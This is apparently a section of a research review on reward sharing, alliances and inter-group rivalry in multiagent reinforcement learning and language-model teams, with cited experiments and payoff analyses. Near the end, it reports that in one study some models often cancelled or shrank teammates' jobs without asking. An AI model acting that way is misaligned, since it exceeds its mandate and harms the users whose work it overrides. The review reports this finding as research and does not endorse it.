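In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) gave each agent a weighted sum of its own reward, its team's average reward and the whole population's average reward. The weights add up to 1.

If the population's average has no weight, an agent that can't identify its opponent should cooperate when

φ[ν(b + c)/2 − c] ≥ ψc

where φ is the weight on the team and ψ the weight on the agent itself. With a cost of 1, a benefit of 5 and teammates in half of all meetings, the agent should cooperate as long as it gives its own reward a weight of no more than one third. The condition printed in the paper puts the limit at one seventh, because it leaves out a factor of (b + c)/2 in the team term.

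The experiments again produced more cooperation than expected from the incentives. Agents rewarded only for their team's results learned to cooperate in five of nine settings, although by the paper's calculation defection earned a higher reward in eight of the nine. When cooperating meant giving up little reward, agents usually still cooperated with a weight of 0.2 on their own reward.

Radke and colleagues also used the game Cleanup, which has a role much like the supporter's. Six agents in three teams of two earn points by picking apples, but apples grow only if someone cleans a river, which earns nothing. Full sharing across the population did not give the best result. In a typical run, four agents cleaned and two picked more than 700 apples each. The cleaners received so much from the pickers that they had little reason to learn to pick apples.

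When each agent put a weight of 0.2 on its own apples and 0.8 on the population's, two agents cleaned and four picked about 600 apples each. The average reward rose from 230 to 306. A weight of 0.8 on the team and 0.2 on the agent itself gave an average of 299. When the team's weight fell to 0.6, the average dropped to 250. Only one of the three teams then divided the work properly, and an agent on another team tried to pick apples and rely on others to clean.

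A little self-interest helps in Cleanup because every apple adds to the total, whoever picks it. Self-interest also gives an agent clearer evidence about which of its actions earned the reward. In Goodman's tournament, the value of a point depends on who scores it, so self-interest can't help as much.

#### Later work on mixed rewards

*Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023) lets agents adjust their own weights as they learn. Radke (2023), in *The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems*, describes his results with this method as preliminary. He also found that agents in larger teams struggled to coordinate in a small test environment. When more teammates shared rewards, agents learned less about which of their actions were valuable.

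Researchers who train teams of language models have to make similar choices:

- *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes a common baseline that adds the team's reward to a separate score for each role, with equal weight on both.
- *COSAC* (2026) blends two rewards on multiple-choice science questions. One is the fraction of agents that answer correctly, and the other rewards them for agreeing on the right answer. Its method for working out each agent's contribution beat the alternatives at all three blends, and by most when only correct agreement counted. The test used just ten questions.
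- Zarov and colleagues, who use only the collective reward, let the agents learn their roles. They point to earlier work in which agents trained on a team reward alone matched methods that estimate individual contributions in the video game StarCraft.

In these methods, the designer decides how much the team's success counts in each agent's reward. Agents with different owners would need some other incentive to join a team.

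### Alliances that nobody assigns

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies whether independent learners form teams on their own. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the others' loss. With three players, two can still gain together at the third's expense, but each may be tempted to let the other make the sacrifice. Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma. They generated 1,000 random three-player games with two actions per player and found that in 54% of them, some fixed policy of one player could put the other two in such a dilemma.

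One of their examples, Odd One Out, closely resembles the choice between leading and supporting. A player wins the whole prize if its action differs from the other two players', and all three share the prize if their actions match. Suppose the third player always makes the same move. If only one of the other two matches it, the one that doesn't wins the whole prize. If neither matches it, the third player wins.

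The player that matches is in effect a supporter with a share of zero. Two allies that took turns in this role would win every game and average half the prize each. If they couldn't coordinate and had to use the same random policy, they would do best by matching the third player three quarters of the time, which would earn each 3/8 of the prize. Instead, the learners tended towards never matching, which earned them nothing.

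Hughes and colleagues found the same failure in a longer game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each. On each turn, a player gives one of its chips to another player or throws it away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, and tied winners share it. Two players that exchanged chips could win half each. But a gift on its own only helps a rival, and the learners soon threw away all their chips and shared the prize three ways.

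When Hughes and colleagues replaced one learner with a program that copied another learner's gifts, that learner began giving it chips, and the pair won. The learner could therefore cooperate with a reliable partner but couldn't get another learner to become one. Goodman's rule solves this problem by specifying the teammates and dividing the prize between them in advance, so neither has to trust the other to reciprocate.

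#### Contracts

Hughes and colleagues then let the agents make contracts. On each turn, an agent could propose a contract that named a partner, an action for that partner and an action of its own. If two agents proposed the same contract, the game forced both to carry it out. Two agents that could sign contracts learned to exchange chips and shut out a third that could not. When all three could sign contracts, they competed to make them.

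Contracts also worked when the game didn't force agents to keep them. Agents had six steps to do what they had promised and lost 1 point if they failed. This version was harder to learn, because agents that were still playing at random broke most of their promises and so learned not to sign any. Hughes and colleagues therefore sometimes made the agents propose matching deals during training. The agents first signed contracts to throw chips away and later signed contracts to exchange them. They exchanged fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because some agents still broke their promises.

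A leader could promise its supporter a share of the prize in a contract, but someone would have to enforce the contract. The leader receives the prize only after the supporter has made its sacrifice, and by then the leader no longer needs the supporter's help.

Research on alliances has since moved to richer games. *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'* (2024) trains agents on a four-player game that John Nash and three colleagues designed around temporary alliances and inevitable betrayal. It proposes the game as a benchmark for agents that must decide when to cooperate or defect.

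### Does rivalry between groups increase cooperation?

Goodman's team has rivals, but its members cooperate because they share a prize. Other experiments test whether competing with another group makes members cooperate more even when their individual interests conflict.

#### Language models in two teams

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, put six copies of a language model into two teams of three. They based the experiment on a theory of human cooperation, which holds that repeated meetings and competition between groups have a much stronger effect together than separately. They compared three conditions:

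- **Repeated play:** All six agents played one another, and each tried to get the highest personal score.
- **Rivalry alone:** Agents played only members of the other team and tried to get the highest group score, which was the sum of the members' points.
- **Both:** All six played one another and tried to get the highest personal and group scores.

The prompts labeled the moves "action a" and "action b" and did not include the opponent's identity or team in the first bout of each match. The table gives the share of cooperative moves in all bouts, then in first bouts. Each result comes from five tournaments.

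| Model | Repeated play | Rivalry alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.23 / 0.26 | 0.32 / 0.39 |
| Phi4 | 0.21 / 0.29 | 0.13 / 0.29 | 0.43 / 0.43 |
| Cogito | 0.50 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.71 | 0.55 / 0.65 |

Adding rivalry to repeated play raised cooperation in Qwen3 and Phi4. Cogito cooperated most under rivalry alone. It also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so Tonini and Galke suspect it didn't understand the game well enough to play for its team.

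The results don't isolate the effect of rivalry. Most of the increase came from matches between teammates, and the condition with rivalry alone had no such matches. The agents' instructions also changed, and an agent told to raise its group's total has an obvious reason to cooperate with a teammate even without a rival team, since mutual cooperation gives the pair 6 points a bout. A condition with a group goal but no rival group would have separated the two explanations. The higher cooperation in first bouts is more interesting, because the agents didn't yet know whether they faced a teammate. However, the confidence intervals for the first and last conditions overlap slightly for Qwen3 and Phi4 and over most of their width for Cogito.

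These agents received their goals in a prompt and didn't learn from rewards. Because their teams competed on summed points, no member had a reason to give up points so that another could finish first. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether language models would learn to act as leaders and supporters.

Competition doesn't always help language models cooperate. *The Energy Society* (2026) cites one study in which pressure to survive made agents in a debate too competitive and worsened their results, and another in which similar pressure led to more cooperative societies.

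#### People competing for nothing

A laboratory experiment separates rivalry from rewards more cleanly. Stringhi, Albertazzi and Gil-Gallen (*Unity Through Rivalry*) had 94 people in Nice play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. After each round, the match continued with probability 0.75. In half of the sessions, each pair also competed against another pair for the higher combined score. The players knew that winning this competition paid nothing.

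The payoffs were 32 each for mutual cooperation and 25 each for mutual defection. When one player betrayed the other, the betrayer got 50 and the other player got 12. Cooperation is barely sustainable at these values. A player who defects against a grim-trigger opponent gains 18 points at once and then loses 7 in each later bout, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the chance of another bout is at least 0.72 (18/25).

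Competition raised cooperation in first bouts from 39% to 55%. Over all bouts, cooperation was 36% with competition and 31% without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. Both differences grew with experience. In the last quarter of the decisions, cooperation was 57% with competition against 36% without it in first bouts, and 39% against 29% over all bouts, and both differences were significant. With competition, fewer players used constant defection and more used grim trigger.

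Stringhi and colleagues explain this by assuming that people enjoy winning. Since the sustainability threshold is so close to the actual chance of continuing, even a small pleasure from winning could make cooperation a safer choice. Their design can't show whether the effect came from the pleasure of winning, the team label or the feedback on wins and losses. They also warn that the result may not carry over to contests in which groups can harm each other. In an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, supporters harm rivals by defecting against them.

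#### Agents that serve different people

Conflicts of interest also arise without a rival group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The users' requests competed for a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar.

The teams did worse than a single agent in all four environments. In one, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64%. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Some other models often cancelled or shrank their teammates' jobs without asking.

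Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead that had no jobs of its own, which improved the results at every team size. When they also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams with four or eight users did better than the single agent. Unlike the leader in a winner-take-all tournament, this lead gained nothing from its position, so the agents had no reason to compete for the role.

In another environment, four agents each wanted a software fix approved before a deadline that left too little time for all four. Teams completed about 80% of the achievable value, because they rarely put the most valuable fixes first. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the agents a priority order and had the lead drop the last fix, teams completed 97%, compared with 92% to 93% for a single agent. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the order. Sonnet 5 agents did so only if they were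 also instructed to drop the last fix.
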